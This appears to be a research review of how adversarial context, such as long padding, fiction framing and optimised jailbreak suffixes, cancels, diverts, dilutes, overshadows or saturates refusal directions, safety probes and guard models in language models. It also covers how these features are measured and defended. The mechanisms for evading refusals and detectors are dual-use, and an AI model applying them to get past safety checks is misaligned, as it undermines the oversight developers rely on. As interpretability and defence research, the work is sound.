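# Whether adversarial context can saturate or cancel safety features in language models

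## Safety features and five ways that context could defeat them

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm. Researchers who record the numbers inside these models find safety features, which are signals that rise when a request is harmful or when the model is about to refuse. Some users try to get past these features with adversarial context, meaning text around a request that changes how the model, or a system monitoring the model, treats the request. Researchers call a successful attempt a jailbreak. They only partly understand how jailbreaks succeed. One possibility is that the added text activates other internal signals, which offset the safety features, outweigh them or push them to the end of their range.

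Suppose a user asks a chat model for an article falsely claiming that a head of state is addicted to heroin, and the model declines. The user then puts the same sentence into a prompt many pages long, among a story outline, formatting instructions and a lot of unrelated text, and the model writes the article. The transcript does not show why the model refused only the first time.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave several models the same harmful tasks with and without up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia text or descriptions of other tasks, placed before or after the request. With padding, one model refused less often and another refused more often, and the researchers suspected that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Refusal rates are therefore weak evidence about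 the internal cause, and finding it requires examining the model's internals.

### How a transformer carries information

The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes the vector at one position. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

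new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory that every layer can read and add to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the final state at a position is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every component along the way. This means one component can cancel another's contribution by adding its negative. The sum alone doesn't show what each component contributed, but a researcher running the model can save each output before it is added.

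An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight on token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all available tokens

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head takes the average of the tokens' vectors with these weights, transforms it and adds the result to the stream. Because the total is fixed, a token's weight can shrink in a longer prompt even if its score stays the same. If one token has a score of 2 and every other token has a score of 0, the first receives 45 percent of the weight among ten tokens but only 0.7 percent among a thousand.

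Normalisation imposes another fixed budget. Before each block reads the stream, the model rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size; in the common variant called RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose that the part of the vector lying along a safety direction has length 3, and that everything else, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector then has length 5, and the safety part amounts to 0.6 of it. If added context raises everything else to 40, the safety part falls to about 0.07 of the whole. The next block reads a much fainter signal even though no component subtracted anything from it. (Learned scaling factors complicate the arithmetic in real models without removing the effect.)

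### Features

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is dangerous". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features from components. A component, such as an attention head, is where computation happens, while a feature is a researcher's hypothesis about a variable the model uses. One component can contribute to many features, and many components can write the same feature.

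Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, together with a strength. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write an activation h as a sum of feature directions v, each multiplied by its strength a. The readout of feature j is the projection of h onto that feature's direction. With directions of length one, it comes to

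v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is interference from other active features, which can be negative. This interference would be zero if all feature directions were orthogonal, but that is impossible in superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Few features are active at once on ordinary text, so the interference stays small. But Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose inputs that activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data.

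The simplest way to find a feature's direction is to take the difference between the average activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found the refusal direction this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A sparse autoencoder can find feature directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of features, under a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. The reconstruction is approximate, and whatever the dictionary misses goes into an error term.

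### Features the model uses and signals a detector reads

In addition to refusal, developers use detectors that score how harmful a prompt or an answer is. A probe is a small classifier that does this using the model's own activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that multiplies each token's activation by a learned vector, averages the results over the prompt and adds a constant. A sigmoid function converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the system intervenes if the score exceeds a threshold. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini.

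A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), most production deployments now use one guard to check the user's request and another to check the answer. The streaming version in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) receives the prompt at the same time as the assistant, then labels each token of the answer as it appears. Companies also combine the two types of detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a probe and a separate classifier working together.

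A probe can detect a signal that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels but does not show whether the model uses the information. To test whether it does, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by erasing the feature during a run and checking whether the model stops refusing.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that a model's representation of a request as harmful and its tendency to decline are separate signals with separate directions. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measure harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a template token that follows it. A detector that reads harmfulness may therefore keep working on a prompt that has switched off refusal. Conversely, a model can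 refuse because of a dangerous sentence in a long document while a probe that averages over the whole document stays below its threshold. A guard model has its own residual stream, attention heads and features, so an attack that disrupts the assistant may leave the guard unaffected, or vice versa. Any claim that context defeated a safety feature therefore needs to specify which feature and which system.

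### Five failures

The proposal examined here is that adversarial context activates competing features that overshadow the safety feature. Swain and Dutta (2026) state an unusually explicit version, the "suppression hypothesis", in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*. In their example, someone recasts a harmful request as fiction, and the new wording activates features related to stories. Those features suppress a safety feature that the request would otherwise have activated. Under this hypothesis, the refusal can fail without any recognisably harmful feature activating.

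Their hypothesis describes one mechanism. In looser use, "overshadowing" has covered at least five, and they leave different traces.

**Cancellation.** The model still writes the safety feature, but other contributions of opposite sign offset it. If the components that respond to the harm add 8 to the readout and the surrounding text causes others to subtract 7, a later layer receives a total of 1. An observer would see the positive contributions at their usual size, alongside new negative ones.

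Swain and Dutta propose two measurements for telling a cancelled feature from an idle one. Drive is the match between the feature's encoder vector and the residual stream, and suppression is the combined strength of the active features that push against the feature. They count a feature as suppressed when its drive is positive and its suppressors are active. But the residual stream is additive, so it already contains the suppressors' output by the time anyone measures the drive. Heavy suppression can therefore lower the measured drive and make a cancelled feature look idle.

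In **diversion**, the safety feature never reaches its normal strength because the components that would write it are attending to other tokens. These components are likely to be attention heads, since a head that detects harm can write only information from the tokens it attends to. The heads' attention weights would shift from the harmful words to the attacker's text, and their output along the safety direction would shrink, with no opposing contribution to account for the loss.

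**Dilution** occurs when other material takes up more of a fixed budget, such as attention, the length of a normalised activation or an average over tokens, and leaves a smaller share for the safety feature. If a probe gives 5 to each of twenty harmful tokens and −1 to each harmless one, the average is 2 with twenty harmless tokens. It falls to −0.88 with 980, so a threshold at zero no longer catches the prompt. Dilution would show up as an average that falls steadily as harmless text is added, while the harmful tokens keep their individual scores.

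Diversion and dilution can both lower a head's attention to the harmful words, and they are not always easy to tell apart. The best way to distinguish them is that diversion depends on the content of the added text, while dilution depends on its quantity. A short passage may be enough for diversion if it scores highly with the right head, whereas almost any filler should cause dilution if there is enough of it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) isolates quantity by holding the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding only harmless ones. It counts sentences because token counts also vary with the wording and with how each model splits text.

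**Overshadowing**, in the narrow sense, means that the safety feature keeps its strength but a competing feature determines the behaviour. The competing feature might represent an instruction to stay in character or to finish a document in a set format. In this case, the safety readout would be as high as on the bare request, the competing feature would also be strong, and weakening only the competing feature would restore refusal. This last test is needed because the model could also comply despite a high readout if the safety feature never controlled refusal.

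**Saturation** occurs when a readout has reached its ceiling or floor, so further evidence no longer changes it. A plain projection has no limit, so saturation requires an operation that imposes one, such as the sigmoid at the end of a probe. If harmless context has driven the probe's raw total down to −12, a harmful sentence that raises it to −9 moves the final score only from 0.000006 to 0.0001. The sigmoid still preserves the order of prompts, and the change is still visible in the raw total. A feature in a sparse autoencoder can lose more information, because it is exactly zero no matter how far below its threshold the input falls. An observer would see a value that stays at one extreme and barely moves when evidence is added to the prompt or removed from it.

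One prompt can cause several of these failures, and one failure can cause another in a later layer. If an early attention head stops attending to the harmful words, a later safety feature that depends on that head will not activate. Someone who examined only the later layer would find no safety signal for the context to cancel or outweigh.

### The rival explanation

The model may also fail to detect the harm at all, because the wording disguises the request or because the model has learned too little about the topic. In that case, no component produces a harmfulness signal at any layer, and the model complies for the same reason that it answers a harmless question. Features do not compete, so a theory of how they compete does not apply.

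If harmfulness is measured only once, at the end of the prompt, this case looks much like complete cancellation, because the readout is low in both. They differ in whether any component wrote the signal before the readout. Evidence of harm may also emerge only as the model writes its answer, so Chua and colleagues take readings during the answer as well as at the end of the prompt.

### What a defender can recover

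The five failures need different remedies. After cancellation, the signal is still present in the individual components' outputs, which a monitor with access to the model's internals could read before they are combined. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compares each component's output with the refusal direction on harmful and harmless prompts, which is the measurement such a monitor needs. Without the harmless prompts, the output of a component that writes towards refusal on every request would be mistaken for evidence of harm.

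An overshadowed feature is easier to use because its signal is intact, so a probe can flag the request even while the model complies. Countering dilution requires combining the detector's evidence differently, for example by scoring short passages separately or taking the highest token score instead of the average. When a score is saturated, the developer can often use the raw value from before the limit was applied. Diversion leaves less signal at the position where the feature should have appeared, but the harmful words are still in the prompt, and processing them again without the surrounding text may produce the missing signal.

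If the model never represented the harm, a probe on its activations cannot detect it, however the designers rearrange those activations or combine the token scores. The developer would have to train the model to recognise such requests, or rely on a separate guard that already does.

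## Overlapping features in small networks and image classifiers

Researchers can calculate cancellation exactly if they know the direction and strength of every feature in a network. Nobody knows these for a large language model, but researchers can build small artificial networks where they are visible, and the last layer of an image classifier comes close. In such networks, a feature can lose its signal even though no component has learned to oppose it, because superposition makes features interfere with each other. In the readout formula that Stevinson and colleagues use, every other active feature adds to the readout its strength multiplied by its overlap (the dot product of the two directions) with the feature being read. When strengths are positive, only features with a negative overlap lower the readout.

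### Accident and selection

The residual stream of Meta's Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If feature directions in a stream of that width are random, their overlaps average zero and have a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Suppose a harmful request activates a safety feature at strength 10, and the surrounding text activates 100 other features at the same strength. Each of the other features adds or subtracts about 0.16 from the safety feature's readout. Most of these contributions offset one another, so their sum has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.16, or about 1.6, and the readout usually stays between 7 and 13. It would fall to zero by chance about once in 13 billion draws.

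Now suppose that the overlaps keep their typical size but are all negative. The 100 contributions add up to −15.6, and the readout drops to −5.6. The safety feature has disappeared from the readout, although the components that detect harm still write it at full strength. Sixty-four such features would bring the readout to zero. An attacker who could choose from 100,000 random directions would need fewer than 20, because the most negative overlaps among them are nearly four times the typical size.

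Arranging the directions better could not remove this risk. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a lower bound on the total squared overlap between features that outnumber their dimensions. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0153, just below 1/64.

Training affects which features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks tend to place features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. Opposed features therefore don't interfere with each other on ordinary data. If language models do the same, the features most opposed to a safety feature would be ones that rarely accompany harmful requests. An attacker could then try to cancel the safety feature by combining a harmful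 request with material that activates those features, though this is a conjecture about language models.

Information can sometimes be recovered even when a readout is cancelled. In the example above, 101 random directions fit easily into 4,096 dimensions, so a detector that knew which other features were active could subtract their contributions and recover the original 10. Shi and colleagues also describe a case where recovery is impossible. Three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has an overlap of −1/2. When all three are equally active, their sum is the zero vector, which is also the activation when none of them is active, so no detector can tell the two situations apart.

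The 100 extra features would also dilute the safety feature. They increase the vector's length to about 100, so after normalisation the safety feature contributes only a tenth of the total. Anyone who saw a faint signal in the next block would have to separate this loss from the loss caused by negative overlaps.

### A classifier with known features

*Toy Models of Superposition* also connected overlap to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network makes a mistake. Its networks compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, ...), and an attacker can use each small ε to change the first reconstructed feature through an unrelated input. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations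 up to a tenth of the average input's length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much of the problem superposition explains in practice, since good explanations without it already existed.

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task for which they could calculate the best attack in advance. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, divided into one block per class. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the list into a small hidden vector and computes a score for each class from that vector. There are more classes than hidden dimensions, so the class directions must overlap. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer, recomputed from the sums, stays the same.

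Suppose that an attacker wants the score of a target class t to overtake that of the source class s. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_t and w_s be the directions from which the network reads the two scores. A perturbation δ changes the hidden vector by Wδ, so the gap between the scores changes by

(w_t − w_s) · Wδ = δ · Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a δ of fixed length maximizes this dot product when it points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). This completes the proof.

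In the trained networks, each class's block writes along nearly the same direction that the network reads that class's score from. The best attack therefore changes the numbers in block i roughly in proportion to w_i · (w_t − w_s). If the class directions were orthogonal, this product would be zero for every class except s and t, and the attacker could succeed only by giving the input more real evidence for t than for s. Because the directions overlap, the attacker can also change the inputs of unrelated classes.

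Shi and colleagues caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula applies to any linear network of this form, whether or not its features overlap, so the evidence for superposition as the cause depends on the experiments.

Stevinson and colleagues searched for attacks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in whichever direction most increases the network's error. They compared these attacks with those the formula predicts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations scored about zero. The agreement was just as close for the two larger networks when they added biases and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, to the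 output.

They then varied the overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In networks with two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent with two classes to 11.1 percent with eight. A network with five dimensions and 20 classes, which also has four classes per dimension, had 33.5 percent accuracy under attack. Extra width helped even when the number of features grew in proportion.

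In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. Developers might therefore be able to protect a safety feature by reserving a direction for it. One direction out of 4,096 would use little capacity, but "harmful" may not be a single feature, and training would have to keep the reserved direction separate in every layer that uses it.

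The same geometry explains when an attack on one network also works on another. If the directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, their dot products are the same, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing the correlations in the training data. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred. If safety features behave this way, an attacker could develop adversarial text on a model whose weights are public and use it against a closed model with a similar arrangement.

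### Image classifiers

Real classifiers put many nonlinear layers between the input and the class scores. Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores to control how much the classes overlapped. In one example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

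The overlaps between class directions predict such side effects. For each successful attack, the researchers compared the predicted effect on every unrelated class with the effect they estimated from the changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The correlation also fell as dimensions were added in two other types of image network.

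This pattern can also appear without an artificial bottleneck. The researchers removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These results show that overlap shapes an attack, but they are weaker evidence that overlap makes the attack possible. On CIFAR-10, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on images with ordinary blur or noise rose from 50 to 77 percent, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Stevinson and colleagues infer from this contrast that a shortage of capacity doesn't fully explain adversarial vulnerability, which seems right. But the wide networks were still easy to fool with little overlap left among their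 class directions, so their vulnerability must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from overlapping features in earlier layers.

### Adversarial training and overlap

If overlap causes vulnerability, making a network robust should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from dense (every feature always present) to sparse (each feature present a tenth of the time). Sparser data produced more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it.

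They then trained new networks on clean and attacked inputs, weighted equally, which is called adversarial training. The attacks were a tenth of the input's length. These networks were more robust and represented fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary network with a robust one in detail and found that the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary one.

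Two of their results suggest that the arrangement of features matters as well as the number. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, even though superposition was increasing. The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their remaining superposition.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct, since nobody can list all their features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, that differed in robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust versions more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong, many-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack barely changed it. The strong attack's effect resembles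 the proposed effect of adversarial context, which is to flood a model with competing features. But a count of active features doesn't show which of them, if any, lowered the correct class's score.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) obtained conflicting results with a different measure. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activation was spread across a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on simple two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. A network can therefore become more robust while representing more features.

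This counts against the claim that more superposition always means more vulnerability. It counts less against the readout formula, which depends on the size and sign of each overlap, because a network could add features and still arrange them so that few combinations are harmful. Both studies of ResNet-18 also depend on autoencoders that may split one feature into several or miss some features entirely. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but leave open how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether vulnerability requires it.

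### From pixels to prompts

An attacker can easily approximate the best perturbation in an image by changing thousands of pixels by tiny amounts. Text can't be adjusted as finely. Each added token activates many features at once, and some of them may strengthen the safety feature.

Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. A model can receive only countably many prompts, whereas its activations lie in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under standard assumptions about how developers initialise and train models, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. Showing that steering can switch off refusal therefore does not prove that a prompt can do so in the same way.

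However, the theorem concerns only exact matches, so it does not rule out cancellation by text. Mishra and colleagues leave close approximations to future work. To cancel a safety feature, an attacker only has to push one readout below a threshold, and a vast range of activations would do that. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens also allows about 10¹⁰² different 20-token prompts. A suitable prompt is harder to find because text is discrete, but one may still exist.

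Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, tested whether feature overlap affects language models. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Steering along one feature made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. When the researchers instead put short passages that activate the first feature before the prompt, the effect was much weaker by their main measure.

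The effect of text on larger models was small and uneven. Gong and colleagues chose words using overlaps from the two small models and added them to prompts for Llama 3.1 70B. Place names entered the 30 most likely next tokens in 28.2 percent of trials, compared with 24.5 percent when the added words were random. For scientific terms in Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 20.4 and 20.2 percent, which is no meaningful difference. Some of the effect may reflect ordinary associations between ideas, since language models acting as judges found a plausible indirect link in 27.7 percent of strongly overlapping pairs. Gong and colleagues tried only to raise the signal of a target feature. They did not test whether text can lower a feature that is already active, as cancelling a safety feature would require.

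Nonlinear layers may also filter out interference. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a negative bias removes small positive ones. Both keep overlap from making an inactive feature look slightly active, but neither restores an active feature that interference has weakened. In the worked example, a ReLU would turn the readout of −5.6 into 0. Filtering could protect the safety feature only at an earlier step, by removing weakly active competing features before they add anything to the residual stream.

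Stevinson and colleagues consider it an open question whether networks filter interference in this way or use it. In their vision transformers, attacks produced the predicted pattern after passing through 12 layers, so nonlinearity alone doesn't block them. Those attacks had the advantage of following the gradient pixel by pixel, and the researchers did not run the same test on large language models. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most where capacity is limited.

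To show that superposition cancelled a safety feature in a language model, researchers would need to find the feature's own contribution intact and trace the loss of its effect to overlaps with features that the added text activated. Measurements of signed contributions from attention heads supply part of this evidence, but a negative contribution could also come from a head that has learned to counteract refusal. Many small negative contributions would point to accidental overlap, while one or two large ones would fit either learned opposition or a pair of features that training had placed in opposite directions.

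## The refusal direction under adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a short string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to the end of a harmful request. The request itself stays the same, so any difference in the model's activations must come from the added tokens. This makes suffixes convenient for studying how context affects a safety feature. Arditi and colleagues used them this way in 2024, and later researchers have built on their method.

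### Finding the direction and testing it

Chat models wrap each user message in a template, which puts a few tokens between the message and the answer. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at each of these tokens in every layer. They tested these candidate directions on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

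They tested for control by removing the direction and by adding it. If r is the direction scaled to length one, removal replaces each activation x with

x − (r · x) r

at every layer and token, so the readout is always zero. Addition puts the original difference vector into the activations at the layer it came from. The researchers did both in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removal made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and addition made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

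The models evidently use this direction, but its meaning is less clear. Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Adding it is also not the exact reverse of removing it. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that adding a similar direction to Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 0.5 stopped the model from answering at all. Explicit refusals reached 84 percent only at a strength of 2, so a model that has stopped answering has not necessarily refused.

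The refusal direction is also not unique. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work that found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, investigated why refusal is still so concentrated. In a small model, OLMo-2 1B, the cause seems to be that refusals in the training data tend to open with the same words, so training pushes the activations in much the same direction each time. More varied openings spread these changes out and made refusal harder to remove. The weakness may therefore come partly from how developers write refusals, and not from a shortage of dimensions.

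### One suffix and an ambiguous measure

Arditi and colleagues tested one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, with one adversarial suffix that worked on it. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

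The random suffixes show that extra length alone doesn't cause the drop. But they don't show that the refusal signal itself shrank, because cosine similarity divides the readout by the length of the whole activation:

cosine = (r · h) / length of h

The cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction falls if the readout along that direction falls, but also if the rest of the activation grows. Suppose the readout is 10 and the part of the activation at right angles to the refusal direction has length 30, which gives a cosine of 0.32. If a suffix raises the other part to 100 and leaves the readout at 10, the cosine drops to 0.10, although nothing has cancelled the refusal signal. A random suffix may not activate other features as strongly as an optimised one, so using random suffixes as a control doesn't exclude this possibility.

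*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared six kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them lowered the cosine, by up to 83 percent. This suggests that the drop is common, but each instance can be interpreted in the same two ways, so testing more attacks with the same measure doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

*COSMIC* (2025) favours cosine similarity because it captures an activation's direction and ignores its magnitude. Cosine similarity also tracks what the next block receives, since RMSNorm makes the readout proportional to the cosine, apart from learned scaling. But a low cosine can result from either dilution or a real loss of the signal.

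Arditi and colleagues also avoided this problem by projecting each attention head's output onto the refusal direction without dividing by the length of the activation. They examined the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less to the refusal direction than with no suffix or a random one. They also attended less to the instruction and more to the suffix. So at least part of the drop is a real loss of output along the refusal direction. But because the researchers chose heads that promote refusal, they could not detect whether other components had started to oppose it. They describe their analysis as incomplete, since it covers a single model and a single suffix.

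### Does the readout itself fall?

The best evidence comes from Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then tried each suffix on harmful questions other than the one it came from, which gave 990,000 pairs of question and suffix per model. For each pair, they measured two changes at the end of the prompt:

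- the push, which is the drop in the raw readout after adding the suffix;
- the orthogonal shift, which is the distance the activation moved at right angles to the refusal direction.

Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict which attacks would succeed from the push, the orthogonal shift, and the readout of the bare question. The push was a strong predictor in every model. When it rose by one standard deviation, with the other predictors at their averages, the odds of success roughly tripled in Llama 3.2 and rose by a factor of 21 to 37 in the other models. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and a larger one raised the odds in two models but lowered them in the other two.

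Successful suffixes therefore reduce the raw readout, which growth in the rest of the activation could not do directly. Still, the study doesn't measure dilution, because the orthogonal shift measures how far the orthogonal part of the activation moves, and that part can move without getting longer. For example, if it has length 30 and turns through a right angle, it moves by about 42 but its length stays the same. To measure dilution, researchers would have to report the length of the activation with and without the suffix.

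Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found a similar result using a different method. They tested four kinds of attack, including suffixes generated by GCG, an automated search method, on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For the successful attacks, they compared the average change in activation with the reverse of the refusal direction and found the two far more closely aligned than chance would predict. This comparison also uses cosine similarity, but for the change in activation rather than the activation itself. Its sign therefore shows whether the average readout rose or fell, and growth at right angles to the refusal direction can't produce a false drop.

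They then intervened. While the models processed the successful attack prompts, the researchers reset the refusal readout to its average on the original harmful requests and left the rest of each activation alone. All four attacks became much less successful, and the quality of the models' answers did not suffer. If the attacks had left the readout intact and only diluted or overshadowed it, resetting it to its usual level would have changed little. (Dilution in an early layer could still have caused later layers to write less of the feature.)

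This experiment is less informative about why the readout fell. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga. Restoring it should therefore produce refusals whether the attack cancelled the signal, diverted the attention heads that write it, or kept the model from recognising the harm. Some models may still recognise the harm internally when the refusal readout is low, which would rule out the third explanation for those models.

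### Diversion or cancellation

The shift in attention that Arditi and colleagues saw suggests diversion. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined this in more detail for GCG suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, and found that the attack depends on information flowing from the suffix to the last template tokens, just before the model starts its answer. Refusal normally takes shape at these tokens, so a suffix that controls what they receive can affect the whole answer.

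Because attention adds up contributions from individual tokens, researchers can separate what the template tokens receive from the harmful instruction and what they receive from the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominate these contributions to an unusual degree. Some suffixes worked on many requests and others on few, and those that worked on the most were also the most dominant. A mitigation aimed at this mechanism at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness on other tasks, so the dominance probably helps cause the jailbreak.

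However, dominance measures how much the suffix contributes, not whether its contribution opposes refusal. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to the harmful words, which would add 10 to the refusal readout at full attention, so the head contributes 8. A suffix then cuts that attention to 30 percent and takes 60 percent for itself. If the suffix tokens carry nothing along the refusal direction, the head now contributes 3, and the loss is entirely due to diversion. If they would add −4 at full attention, they contribute −2.4 and the total is only 0.6. Diversion then accounts for 5 of the lost 7.4 and cancellation for the remaining 2.4. The suffix dominates the head's attention in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the signed contribution of each group of tokens.

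Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, provide more evidence of diversion. They divided each head's attention to the harmful request during an attack by its attention to the same request when it appeared alone. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 when the search for a suffix began and about 0.3 when it ended. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so the drop during the search must be due to its content. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern, as did two other kinds of attack. But these figures cover all the heads in a model, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal.

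Hu and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by sharpening attention, which concentrates it on the tokens with the highest scores, and fewer attacks succeeded. They point out that attention may either return to the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or settle on the attacker's text, so that the model misses the harmful intent and writes something harmless. The defence is useful in both cases, but only the first would confirm that the attack had succeeded because attention had moved away from the harmful request.

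Diversion of attention away from the request doesn't seem to explain every successful attack. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that when the adversarial text comes before the request, an attack can succeed even though most layers still attend mainly to the request. Either a few important heads attend less to the request and the averages hide this, or the adversarial text works through what it adds to the model's activations rather than by drawing attention away.

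*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* links adversarial suffixes to attention sinks and traces the sinks' effect to the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token, often a punctuation mark or the start of the text, that attracts far more attention than its content seems to warrant. Suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and weakening their influence reduced attack success by up to 84 percent. A sink could weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, by adding a component to the model's activations that opposes the refusal direction, or both.

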